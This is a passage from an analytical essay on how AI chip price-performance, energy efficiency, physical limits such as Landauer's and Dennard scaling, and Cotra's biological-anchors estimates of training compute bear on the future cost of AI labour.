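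Energy efficiency currently matters more for the number of AI workers than for the cost of each. Nvidia's B300 is rated at 1,100 watts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour it uses about 11 cents of electricity an hour before cooling. The slightly older B200 rented for $6.75 an hour in September 2026. Halving the energy each AI worker uses would therefore hardly change its hourly cost, but a data centre with a fixed power supply could run twice as many workers.

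### Price-performance of AI chips

Price-performance is the trend that bears most directly on the cost of AI labour, and it is also one of the fastest. Epoch AI reports that it grew 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. At 49 percent a year, it doubles every 1.7 years. In the first example, prices halve every two years and take twenty years to fall a thousandfold. The same fall would take 17 years at Epoch AI's central rate, and between 14 and 23 years across the interval.

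Epoch AI divided the total speed of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by total spending on them, in constant 2025 dollars. This weights each chip by the money spent on it, so an excellent chip that few people buy barely affects the average. To compare chips that work with numbers of different lengths, Epoch AI multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits in each number. The H100's 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers become 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations a second. A chip that does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers gets the same score, so the method mostly avoids counting a switch to shorter numbers as progress.

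Nvidia's chips usually double their speed when the numbers they process are half as long. The B300 more than triples its speed, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, who list it at 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. Multiplying speed by the number of bits therefore makes the chip look 56 percent better at 4 bits than at 8, but an AI developer whose model needs 8-bit numbers doesn't benefit from this difference.

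Growth was also uneven. From 2023 to mid-2024, price-performance rose by only about 6 percent a year, because most of the money went to the H100 and the similar H200, whose price fell only slowly. It then began to roughly double each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. The two main Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, offer about 1.8 and 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. Their share of spending in Epoch AI's data rose from 20 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to 79 percent a year later. Once nearly all buyers have switched, the average can't rise much further until another generation replaces Blackwell.

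A growth rate fitted to twelve quarters that include one large jump depends on where the series starts and ends. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold gain, or about 40 percent a year. A longer comparison supports the higher figure. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast, so a dollar buys 37 times as much speed. Over nine years, that is also 49 percent a year.

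Del Sozzo and colleagues got a similar result using launch prices that were not weighted by sales. They found that 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 41 percent a year between 2007 and 2025, without adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI's unadjusted figure is 45 percent. The two studies are not fully independent, since Del Sozzo and colleagues took some prices from Epoch AI, but their agreement makes it unlikely that the recent growth is just an effect of the Blackwell launch. For 32-bit numbers, the format in Our World in Data's chart, Del Sozzo and colleagues found slower growth of 31 percent a year.

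Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, looked at the cost of computing more broadly, including different types of chip and cloud services, and found that it was still falling rapidly, but more slowly than before the mid-2010s. Buyers of AI chips have therefore fared better than the general slowdown in transistors would suggest.

Epoch AI's figures have several limits besides their use of peak speeds. Most AI chips have no list price, so the researchers estimated a representative price for each from reported deals and statements by executives. These prices cover only the chip or its module, not the rest of the server. The researchers also held each chip's price constant over time, except for the H100 and H200. The series ends before the rise in rental prices during 2026.

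Chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves are hard to compare with Nvidia's, because Epoch AI priced them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, while its prices for Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's profit. On these figures, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. But if Nvidia's production cost is about a quarter of its price, as its overall gross margin implies, a GB300 priced at production cost would score about 9. The comparison therefore reflects Nvidia's profit more than the quality of the chips. That profit is still a real cost to an employer, and competition could reduce it without any technical progress.

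| Trend | Latest evidence | How the figure was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Doubling every 2.4 years, possibly every 3 | Later half of Wikipedia's list (The Stochastic Parrot); remark by Gelsinger (TechRadar) |
| Density, on-chip memory | 13 percent gain from 7 nm to 5 nm | Estimate cited in *Exstill* |
| Cost per transistor, main memory | Flat for over a decade | Cost per byte of DRAM (*The Future of Memory*) |
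| Computing per joule | Up 55 percent a year, 2007 to 2025 | Peak 16-bit speed over rated power, Nvidia's fastest chips (Del Sozzo and colleagues) |
| Price-performance | Up 49 percent a year, 2023 to 2025 | Peak speed per dollar, adjusted for number length and weighted by spending (Epoch AI) |

### How AI chips kept improving

The speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers grew by 62 percent a year from 2007 to 2025, doubling every 1.43 years, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. This was faster than Moore's law, even though growth in transistor counts was slowing. Some of the methods behind this growth give only a one-time gain.

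The largest contribution came from specialisation. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. In 2017 Nvidia added units called Tensor Cores, which multiply matrices (grids of numbers), the operation that makes up most AI computation. Each of the first Tensor Cores did 64 of each per cycle. Together with the hardware for 16-bit numbers that Nvidia had introduced a year earlier, Tensor Cores raised speed roughly tenfold.

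A company can make the switch to matrix units only once. In 2017, AMD's best chip was a fifth as fast as Nvidia's on 16-bit numbers, but AMD added matrix units in 2020 and was slightly ahead by 2025. Designers can still enlarge the matrix units, partly by taking space from functions that AI doesn't need, but eventually there will be little left to remove. Nvidia has already cut back the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use for simulations, and its fastest chips have become slower at it since 2022.

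Shorter numbers have a more obvious limit. Halving the length of numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, because the circuits are smaller and each number takes half the memory. AI chips have gone from 32 bits to 4, which is three halvings and an eightfold gain. Two more would reach a single bit, and a model becomes less accurate if its numbers are too coarse. Del Sozzo and colleagues call it implausible that such reductions could continue. They criticise "Huang's law", a popular claim about the speed of GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, because it mixes 16-bit and 4-bit speeds and so gives almost double their own growth rate.

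In 2020, Nvidia also doubled the theoretical speed of its Tensor Cores by letting them skip zeros when at least two of every four numbers are zero. Many programs can't use this, and it too is a one-time gain.

Making chips larger is easier to repeat, but it saves less money. The machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose only a limited area at once, and Nvidia's chips had nearly reached that limit. Since Blackwell, Nvidia has joined separate pieces of silicon, called dies, so that they work as one chip, and it could join more. But two dies use about twice as much silicon as one, so the chip's speed doubles without a comparable gain per dollar. Using smaller dies does save some money, because they are less likely to contain a defect.

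The power used by Nvidia's fastest chip rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. More power lets a chip do more work, but it also requires more electricity generation and cooling. Prices across all of Nvidia's data-centre chips also rose by about 15 percent a year, so speed per dollar grew by only 41 percent a year, while speed per chip grew by 62 percent.

AI may itself become a source of better chip designs. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had reduced the circuit area of the matrix unit in Jalapeño, its first chip for running AI models, by about 10 percent, and that of another arithmetic unit by 13 percent. It also claimed improvements of up to 14 percent in the power, speed and area of AMD's main GPU design, and described this as a year of progress in less than five months. All these figures come from OpenAI and concern its own product. A 14 percent gain in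 price-performance would equal about four months of progress at Epoch AI's rate, so the method would have to keep producing gains of this size to change the trend much.

Memory has improved far more slowly than arithmetic. In 2016 Nvidia started using high-bandwidth memory, which stacks layers of DRAM and connects them to the processor with a very wide interface. This more than doubled the rate at which the processor could fetch data. Even so, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar grew by only 7.8 percent a year, doubling about every nine years. According to *Towards Memory Specialization*, the industry's plans for stacking stop at 20 layers because of cost and complexity.

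A language model has to fetch its stored numbers from memory as it generates each token. When memory can't keep up, raising a chip's peak speed lowers its utilisation, and the cost of an hour of AI labour falls more slowly than price-performance improves. At 7.8 percent a year, a thousandfold improvement would take about 92 years instead of 17. That is a worst case, since one fetch can serve many users at once and programmers can write software that moves less data.

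New manufacturing processes do less to reduce the energy used to move data than the energy used for arithmetic. In measurements cited by *Exstill*, the energy needed for arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3 between two generations, while the energy needed to fetch data from a small block of SRAM fell by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.4. The energy needed to reach memory outside the chip through a conventional interface did not change.

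### Better chips and everything else

The computing available to AI has grown much faster than price-performance. According to Epoch AI figures updated in November 2026, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, and the computing used to train the leading language models by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Price-performance has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year.

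These rates multiply, so the remaining growth in chip sales is 2.5 / 1.49, or about 1.7 times a year, and most of it must come from buyers spending more. For training, the remaining growth is 5 / 1.49, or about 3.4 times a year, which is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs are rising 3.5 times a year. Developers use more chips at once and run them for longer.

To divide the credit, it helps to count in orders of magnitude, because growth rates that multiply can then be added:

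| | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Share from better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.49 times | 0.17 | |
| Computing power of chips sold | 2.5 times | 0.40 | About two fifths |
| Training compute of leading models | 5 times | 0.70 | About a quarter |

The split is approximate because the three rates cover different periods. In 2023, the computing power of the chips sold grew about sixfold while price-performance hardly changed, so almost all the growth came from spending. Epoch AI's quarterly data allow a comparison over the same dates. From the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, spending on the chips in the study rose 2.7 times and performance per dollar rose 2.5 times, so better chips account for nearly half the growth in computing power. Starting from the first quarter of 2023 reduces their share to a quarter, because spending rose 16-fold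 over that longer period.

Hennessy described the same gap in his Stanford University slides. He put growth in demand for AI computing at four times a year, about twice the growth rate of GPUs, and wrote that more chips running for longer have to make up the difference, which takes more power and money. Six of the largest data-centre companies were on track to spend over $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, about double their 2025 record, according to *Media Monitor*.

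Developers can't double their spending every year for long. At its current pace, training compute would grow about 3,100-fold in five years. If developers' budgets stopped growing, chips improving by 49 percent a year would increase it about 7-fold over the same period.

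## How far chips can still improve

If price-performance kept growing at 49 percent a year, a dollar would buy about 50 times as much computing in ten years and 2,900 times as much in twenty. The main physical obstacle is heat. Every operation turns electricity into heat, and a chip that can't get rid of it has to run more slowly, so further progress depends on doing each operation with less energy.

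### Why smaller transistors stopped saving so much energy

Until about 2005, shrinking a transistor also made it faster and more efficient. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. If a manufacturer reduces every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by 30 percent, twice as many transistors fit into the same area, and each can switch about 1.4 times as fast. The energy of one switch is proportional to the transistor's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. Both fall by 30 percent, so the energy falls to about a third. Twice as many transistors, switching 1.4 times as often and using a third of the energy per switch, give off the same heat per square millimetre as before.

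This relationship, known as Dennard scaling, explains why, as Moore remarked in 1965, smaller circuits could run faster at the same power per unit area. With a new generation of chips every two years, it would double computing per joule about every 1.3 years, close to the historical doubling time of 1.5 years.

Engineers could not keep lowering the voltage because transistors leak. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on the gate electrode raises or lowers an energy barrier. Electrons vary in thermal energy, so a few cross the barrier even when the switch is off. The fraction that can cross a barrier of height *E* is proportional to e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. Changing the current tenfold therefore requires changing the gate voltage by at least (*kT*/*q*) × ln 10, where *q* is the charge of an electron. At room temperature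 this is 60 millivolts, however small the transistor is.

Below the switching point, lowering the gate voltage by 60 millivolts cuts a transistor's current by a factor of ten at most. A swing of 300 millivolts can therefore cut it by a factor of 100,000 at most, and each 60 millivolts taken off that swing makes the leakage ten times worse. If voltages had kept falling by 30 percent every two years from about 1 volt in 2005, they would now be around 0.03 volts, but chips run at about 0.7 volts. Ho and colleagues cite a theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts, at which a transistor carries only about four times as much current on as off. Clock speeds stalled as well. The H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz, about half the speed of Intel's fastest Pentium 4 in 2004, and gets its performance from doing many operations in parallel.

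Manufacturers reduced leakage by changing the transistor's shape. In the FinFET, which became standard during the 2010s, the gate wraps around three sides of the channel that carries the current. According to Ho and colleagues' figures, 80 billion transistors of the older flat type, the number in an H100, would leak 520 watts, while the same number of good FinFETs would leak about 0.01 watts. But a better shape can only bring a transistor closer to the 60-millivolt limit, not below it, so the voltage did not start falling quickly again.

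### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

Wires have benefited less than transistors from shrinking. To send a bit, a chip charges a wire, and the energy this takes depends on the wire's length and the voltage. On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, which has barely changed in 15 years. Charging one centimetre of wire to 0.7 volts therefore stores about half a picojoule (half a trillionth of a joule), more than an arithmetic operation uses. Chips also contain more wire than they used to, and now have kilometres of it.

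The figures below are Ho and colleagues' rough values for modern processors, converted from single bits to a 16-bit number where necessary.

| Step | Energy for a 16-bit number, picojoules | Compared with one operation |
|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation | 0.15 | 1 |
| Moving the number across the chip | 10 | 64 times |
| Moving it to another chip | 16 to 160 | 110 to 1,100 times |
| Reading it from main memory | 80 | 530 times |

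An H100 doing 10^15 operations a second would use 80,000 watts if it had to read a new number from memory for each one. It is rated at 700 watts, so it can reach its top speed only on work that uses each number many times after fetching it, such as multiplying large matrices. It can't reach that speed when generating text for a single user, because it uses each number it fetches for only one token.

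### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

Thermodynamics sets a much lower floor. Erasing a bit releases heat of at least *kT* ln 2, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature, a limit Rolf Landauer of IBM derived in 1961. Before erasure the bit can be in either of two states, and afterwards it is always in the same one, so its entropy falls by *k* ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must absorb enough heat to raise their entropy by at least that much.

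One 16-bit operation on a modern chip uses about 50 million times the minimum energy. A conventional chip could never close most of this gap of seven or eight orders of magnitude, because a single operation involves many switching transistors, and each needs far more than the minimum energy to hold its state reliably against thermal motion. The chip also has to charge the wires between the transistors.

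### A ceiling for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues estimated how much room for improvement is left after allowing for these needs. They considered 4-bit operations, which take the least energy, and added the energy used by transistors to that used by wires.

They estimated the transistors' energy use per operation by multiplying the energy of one switch by the number of switches. They assumed a reliable switch needs between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, or roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum. Their lowest count is 30 switches, because a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any one time. Their highest is 3,000, because real chips also need transistors to control the calculation, and the H100 appears to use about ten times as many transistors per operation as a multiplier alone would need.

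For the wires, they multiplied capacitance per metre, the average length of a wire, the number of wires charged per operation and the square of the voltage. The capacitance could stay as it is or fall tenfold. Average lengths range from 12.5 to 190 nanometres, depending on how small transistors get, and voltages from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. These inputs give anything from about 2 × 10^13 to 10^19 operations per joule. (The paper prints a top value of 1.3 × 10^18, but its own inputs multiply out to ten times that.)

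Ho and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges. Their central estimate of the maximum efficiency was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five, so one standard deviation either way gives a range from about 40 to about 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

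The voltage is one of the weakest inputs. Ho and colleagues cite researchers who think that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, about 0.2 to limit leakage and 0.3 to deliver enough current. Fixing the voltage at 0.5 and leaving everything else at its midpoint lowers the maximum gain from 207-fold to about 80-fold. The calculation also overstates the possible gain because it counts only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and omits the long trips to memory that dominate the table above. However, the ceiling would be too low for machines built on different principles, such as optical or reversible computers, which Ho and colleagues excluded.

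How soon chips reach the ceiling depends on which past trend continues. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that computing per joule doubled every 1.57 years in Nvidia's fastest chips. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for GPUs working with 32-bit numbers. Progress has been slower since the H100. The B300 does about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second on 1,100 watts, which is 1.45 times as many per joule as the H100 did three years earlier. At that pace, efficiency doubles every 5.6 years.

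| Doubling time of computing per joule | 40-fold ceiling | 207-fold ceiling | 1,000-fold ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 years (Nvidia's fastest chips, 2007 to 2025) | 2030 | 2034 | 2038 |
| 2.7 years (GPUs, 32-bit numbers) | 2036 | 2043 | 2049 |
| 5.6 years (H100 to B300, 16-bit numbers) | 2052 | 2065 | 2078 |

The early dates for reaching the ceiling are unlikely, because the fastest trend includes one-time gains such as matrix units. The late dates imply slower improvement in the meantime, which doesn't help anyone who needs cheap computing soon. Using shorter numbers helps somewhat. At 4 bits, the B300 does about 1.3 × 10^13 operations per joule, nine times the H100's figure at 16 bits.

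### What the ceiling means for the price of labour

Ho and colleagues calculated that running a $30,000 H100 for five years uses only about $3,000 of power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if cheaper manufacturing made the chips free, the total cost at current power use would fall only from $33,000 to $3,000, a factor of 11. A thousandfold fall would also require at least a 90-fold gain in energy efficiency, which is below the central estimate of the ceiling but above the lower end of the range.

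How much this physical limit matters for AI labour depends on *F*, the computing speed one AI worker needs. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the limit would hardly matter to a business, because an H100 running at full speed uses only about 7 cents of electricity an hour. At 10^20 FLOP/s, the low end of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for the brain, the electricity would cost about $7,100 an hour today and still about $35 at the ceiling in Ho and colleagues' central estimate. Conventional chips could then never do the work for $25 an hour at current electricity prices, even if the hardware were free. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed a similar ceiling, of about two orders of magnitude.

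### The plan for smaller transistors

The chip industry has a plan for the next fifteen years. The Belgian research centre imec, which develops manufacturing methods with chip makers, updated its roadmap in May 2026. The roadmap runs from today's 2-nanometre generation, N2, through A14, A10, A7, A5, A3 and A2. The "A" stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, but the names no longer correspond to the size of anything on the chip.

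The newest chips already use nanosheet transistors, in which current flows through a stack of thin horizontal sheets, each surrounded by the gate. imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* explains that this design gives the gate better control over short channels and lets designers make circuits smaller. imec expects nanosheets to last at least three generations. The complementary FET, or CFET, would come next. It puts the two types of transistor used in logic circuits, n-type and p-type, on top of each other instead of side by side.

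Engineers measure the gain in "tracks", the number of parallel wires that fit across a standard logic cell. These cells are the basic building blocks of a circuit, and fewer tracks make them smaller. The figures below come from imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* and Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), a guide to the May roadmap.

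| Generation | Transistor | Cell height | Extra density from fewer tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Nanosheet | 6 tracks | |
| A14 and A10 | Nanosheet | 5.5 tracks | 9 percent |
| A7 | Nanosheet at its limit | 4.5 tracks | 22 percent |
| A7 or later, to at least A3 | CFET | 3 tracks | 50 percent |

imec says that the CFET will most likely arrive with A7, but its article gives no years. Always Be Curious puts A7 in the early 2030s and A2 around 2041, and TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) dates A3 in between.

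From N2 to A3, the area of a standard cell would shrink by a factor of about 3.2. Fewer tracks per cell account for a factor of 2, closer wires for about 1.3 and closer gates for about 1.2. If A3 arrives in 2038, the density of logic cells will double about every seven years. Doubling every two years would multiply density by 64 over the same twelve-year period.

The CFET is also far from ready for a factory. At a 2026 conference, imec reported a new way to connect the lower transistor from the back of the silicon, which increased that transistor's current fivefold. The share of lower transistors that worked rose from 45 to 85 percent, but a commercial chip needs practically all of its billions of transistors to work. imec is also studying a version in which manufacturers pattern the two layers separately. This makes each step simpler, but manufacturers have to flip the wafer twice, which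 distorts it and makes the layers hard to align.

### What each generation costs

Factories for the newest chips have become very expensive. In 2024 TSMC put the cost of three planned factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. Few companies can invest that much, but the cost per chip is modest as long as the factory stays busy. A factory that processed 20,000 wafers a month for five years, with about 60 chips of the H100's size on each, would spread $22 billion over 72 million chips. That is about $300 per chip, or 1 percent of what an H100 sells for. Rising factory costs are therefore more likely to limit the number of manufacturers and how quickly they can expand than to raise the price of AI labour.

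Research has also become less productive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) calculates that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The exact factor is uncertain because the paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers, and some of that spending went on things other than density. On these figures, the industry has had to increase its research effort by about 7 percent a year, doubling it every decade, to keep density growing at a constant rate. If research budgets stopped growing, Moore's law would slow even without a new physical obstacle.

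### Alternatives to conventional chips

Stacking silicon in layers is the most advanced alternative. High-bandwidth memory already uses it, and since 2022 AMD has sold processors with an extra layer of SRAM attached to the main chip. Stacking saves energy by shortening the wires between memory and arithmetic, where chips now use most of their energy. In imec's roadmap, the interposer, the piece of silicon that connects an AI chip to its memory, would also store data. According to Always Be Curious, the memory there would become 7.5 times as dense between N2 and A2, and its bandwidth per square millimetre would grow 200-fold between A14 and A2. These are targets for 2041. Stacking does less to reduce the cost of arithmetic, because every layer needs its own silicon and the inner layers are hard to cool.

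Optical links are also close to wide use. Sending a signal further takes hardly any more energy through a glass fibre, but it takes more through a wire because a longer wire needs more charge. Nvidia announced network switches with built-in optical connections in 2025, and imec plans to bring such connections into the chip package at A10. Calculating with light is much less advanced. In 2025 Lightmatter published results for an optical processor that ran standard neural networks accurately. It performed 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion operations per joule, a little over half the efficiency of an H100.

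Brain-like chips keep memory and arithmetic close together, as neurons and synapses do. IBM's NorthPole, which its designers described in 2023, classified images with about 25 times the energy efficiency of a GPU made with a comparable manufacturing process. But it stores everything in 224 megabytes of on-chip memory. The weights of the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone take up about 800 gigabytes, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, so they would fill more than 3,500 such chips. NorthPole also can't train models. Brain-like chips are more efficient for small models, but nobody has shown that this advantage carries over to the largest ones at a competitive price.

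Reversible computing is the only one of these approaches that could get below Landauer's limit, because a reversible computer avoids erasing information. It would also recover most of the energy stored in its circuits instead of turning it into heat, but to do this it has to charge and discharge the circuits slowly. Developers have made small test circuits that recover some energy, but no reversible processor runs large AI models. Reversible chips would also be uneconomical at the moment, because if a chip runs at a tenth of the speed, the same work needs ten times as many chips, and electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of owning an H100. They would make sense if hardware became very cheap compared with power, or if a data centre could not get more power at any price.

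### Have GPUs stopped improving?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks chip improvement has already ended. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay from December 2025, he wrote that "GPUs maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". In his view, Nvidia has since relied on features it can add only once, such as matrix units, faster memory and numbers with fewer bits, and 4-bit arithmetic was the last of them. He argued that adding more arithmetic units would not help, because memory could not supply them with data fast enough. He expected improvements in how racks of chips work together to run out in 2026 or 2027.

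Dettmers concluded from this that AI progress will soon stall. Each further step in a model's ability takes exponentially more computing. While GPUs were improving exponentially, developers could pay for these steps with roughly constant increases in spending. Without better GPUs, spending has to grow exponentially, and Dettmers thought that could continue for only one or two more years. He also argued that a true AGI would have to do physical work, for which training data are too expensive to collect.

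A fair test of the claim about 2018 starts with Nvidia's V100 from 2017, which already had matrix units, 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory. Starting with the P100 from 2016, which had no matrix units, would count their introduction as progress. The V100 did about 1.2 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second and cost roughly $10,000, which gives 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. An H100 at $26,000 to $30,000 gives about three times as much 16-bit performance per dollar, before inflation. By Epoch AI's measure, the GB300 improves on the H100 by another factor of 2.3. After inflation, a dollar therefore bought eight to nine times as much performance in 2025 as in 2017, or five to six times as much if the GB300 gets no extra credit for its very fast 4-bit arithmetic.

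So performance per cost did not peak in 2018, but these gains amount to only about 24 to 32 percent a year, well below the 49 percent from the P100 comparison. Dettmers was right that one-time features account for much of the headline progress. At 24 percent a year, a thousandfold improvement takes 32 years, compared with 17 years at 49 percent.

Results on real workloads support this. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that, when running one of DeepSeek's large models, each GB200 chip read 3.8 times as many tokens per second as an H100 and wrote 4.8 times as many. Without 4-bit arithmetic and some other shortened number formats, it read about 2.7 times as many and wrote about 3.3 times as many. The closely related B200 rented for about twice as much as an H100 in September 2026. At that price ratio, a GB200 would process roughly twice as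 many tokens per dollar as an H100 with the shorter formats, and 1.3 to 1.6 times as many without them.

More memory can help too. SemiAnalysis found that a GB300 produced up to 2.83 times as much output as a GB200 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although it has the same memory bandwidth and only 1.5 times the memory capacity and 4-bit computing speed. The extra memory let the software avoid an inefficient way of dividing the model. The gain peaked at one response speed and was smaller at others.

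Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied to Dettmers within a week. He argued that developers waste most of the computing power they already have, as summarised in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025). Large training runs often reach only about 20 percent of the chips' peak speed, and running a finished model often uses less than 10 percent. He added that developers had trained the models then available on older chips, so those models did not yet reflect the effect of the newest ones. The two continued the argument in January on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

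In the formula for the cost of an AI worker, Dettmers's argument concerns *p*, the peak speed of a chip, and Fu's concerns *u*, its utilisation, so both can be right. If a finished model runs at 5 percent utilisation instead of the 30 percent in the earlier example, an hour of AI labour costs $40 instead of $6.70, and better software could recover the difference. But this gain is also limited, because utilisation can't exceed 100 percent. Raising utilisation in training from 20 to 60 percent would triple the useful computing, but progress of 49 percent a year would do the same in less than three years.

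Part of the waste also comes from the memory problem that Dettmers describes, and programmers can't remove all of it. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, the B200's memory bandwidth would in theory let it write about 3,000 tokens a second for a single user of one model, but GPUs come nowhere near this. Much of the delay comes from starting and synchronising many small programs, which better software can reduce. However, the time a GPU waits for data to start arriving from memory has not improved from one generation to the next.

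Human-level AI could still be possible even if GPUs never improved again. Better algorithms can reduce the computing a task needs, and Dettmers pointed out that small companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai had nearly caught up with the leading developers using far fewer resources. His general rule that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources also fits the history of chips badly. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, research effort grew 18-fold while the density of chips grew more than a millionfold. The requirement that an AI do physical work counts much more directly against a robot plumber than against a system that does office work. For office work, his conclusion holds only if developers cannot afford enough chips to train a capable system, and he did not estimate how much computing that training would take.

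## Forecasts of the computing power needed for training

Nobody knows how much computing it would take to train a drop-in worker, because nobody has trained one. The most detailed attempt to estimate it is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, considered a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a higher bar than doing a bookkeeper's job, but the same method can be used for either. She first estimated the computing needed for training with 2020 algorithms, then worked out when a developer could afford it.

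### Six guesses at the requirement

Cotra used the human brain as her guide, but the amount of computing it implies depends on what one counts as the brain's training.

Cotra's lowest estimate is based only on the computation a brain performs in one person's lifetime. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Neural networks learn much less efficiently than children. For example, OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, and it was nowhere near transformative. Children may also be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects. Cotra therefore multiplied the figure by a thousand, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary, and got 10^27 FLOP.

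Her highest estimate counts all the computing done by animal nervous systems since neurons evolved. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm, or 10^4 FLOP/s. That gives a total of 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP over roughly 10^16 seconds of evolution.

Three estimates in between are for neural networks of about the brain's size. They follow a formula:

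**Training compute = F × H × D**

*F* is the computing speed of the finished system, as in the formula for the cost of an AI worker. Cotra used 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. *D* is the number of data points the network has to learn from. It grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. She assumed about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

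*H* is the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback after every word. One that handles customer service calls might need a few minutes, and one that has to learn new skills might need months. Cotra measured *H* in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the amount of data a person takes in during a second. She considered values from one second to 32 years plausible, and called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty.

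In the middle of the range, *H* is about 8.8 hours, or 32,000 seconds. Her median for this case implies about 10^14 data points, so training takes 10^16 × 32,000 × 10^14, or about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The network would train on about 100 billion years of experience.

Raising *F* tenfold raises the training requirement almost a hundredfold, because a network that performs more FLOP/s usually has more parameters and so needs more data as well. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that the brain performs at least 10^20 FLOP/s, and the network has to match it, training would take at least seven orders of magnitude more computing power than Cotra estimated.

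Cotra's remaining estimate assumes that the network needs only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the human genome, but that each data point covers years of experience. She doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact network.

| Estimate | Basis | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A person's first 32 years, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10^31 | 20% |
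| Genome | As many parameters as bytes in the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgement of how likely each estimate is to be right. She reserved the last 10 percent for the possibility that even the amount of computation performed over the course of evolution would not be enough, and assumed that in this case transformative AI would not arrive this century.

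She also ruled out very low requirements. The game-playing program AlphaStar used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. She argued that if so little computing could produce a transformative model, some company would already have made one. This adjustment raised the lifetime median from 10^27 to the 10^28 in the table.

### From a requirement to a date

Cotra then forecast how large a training run developers could afford each year. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for training every two to three years. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* describes her spending forecast, which started with a $1 billion training run in 2025 and doubled every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the largest national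 economy.

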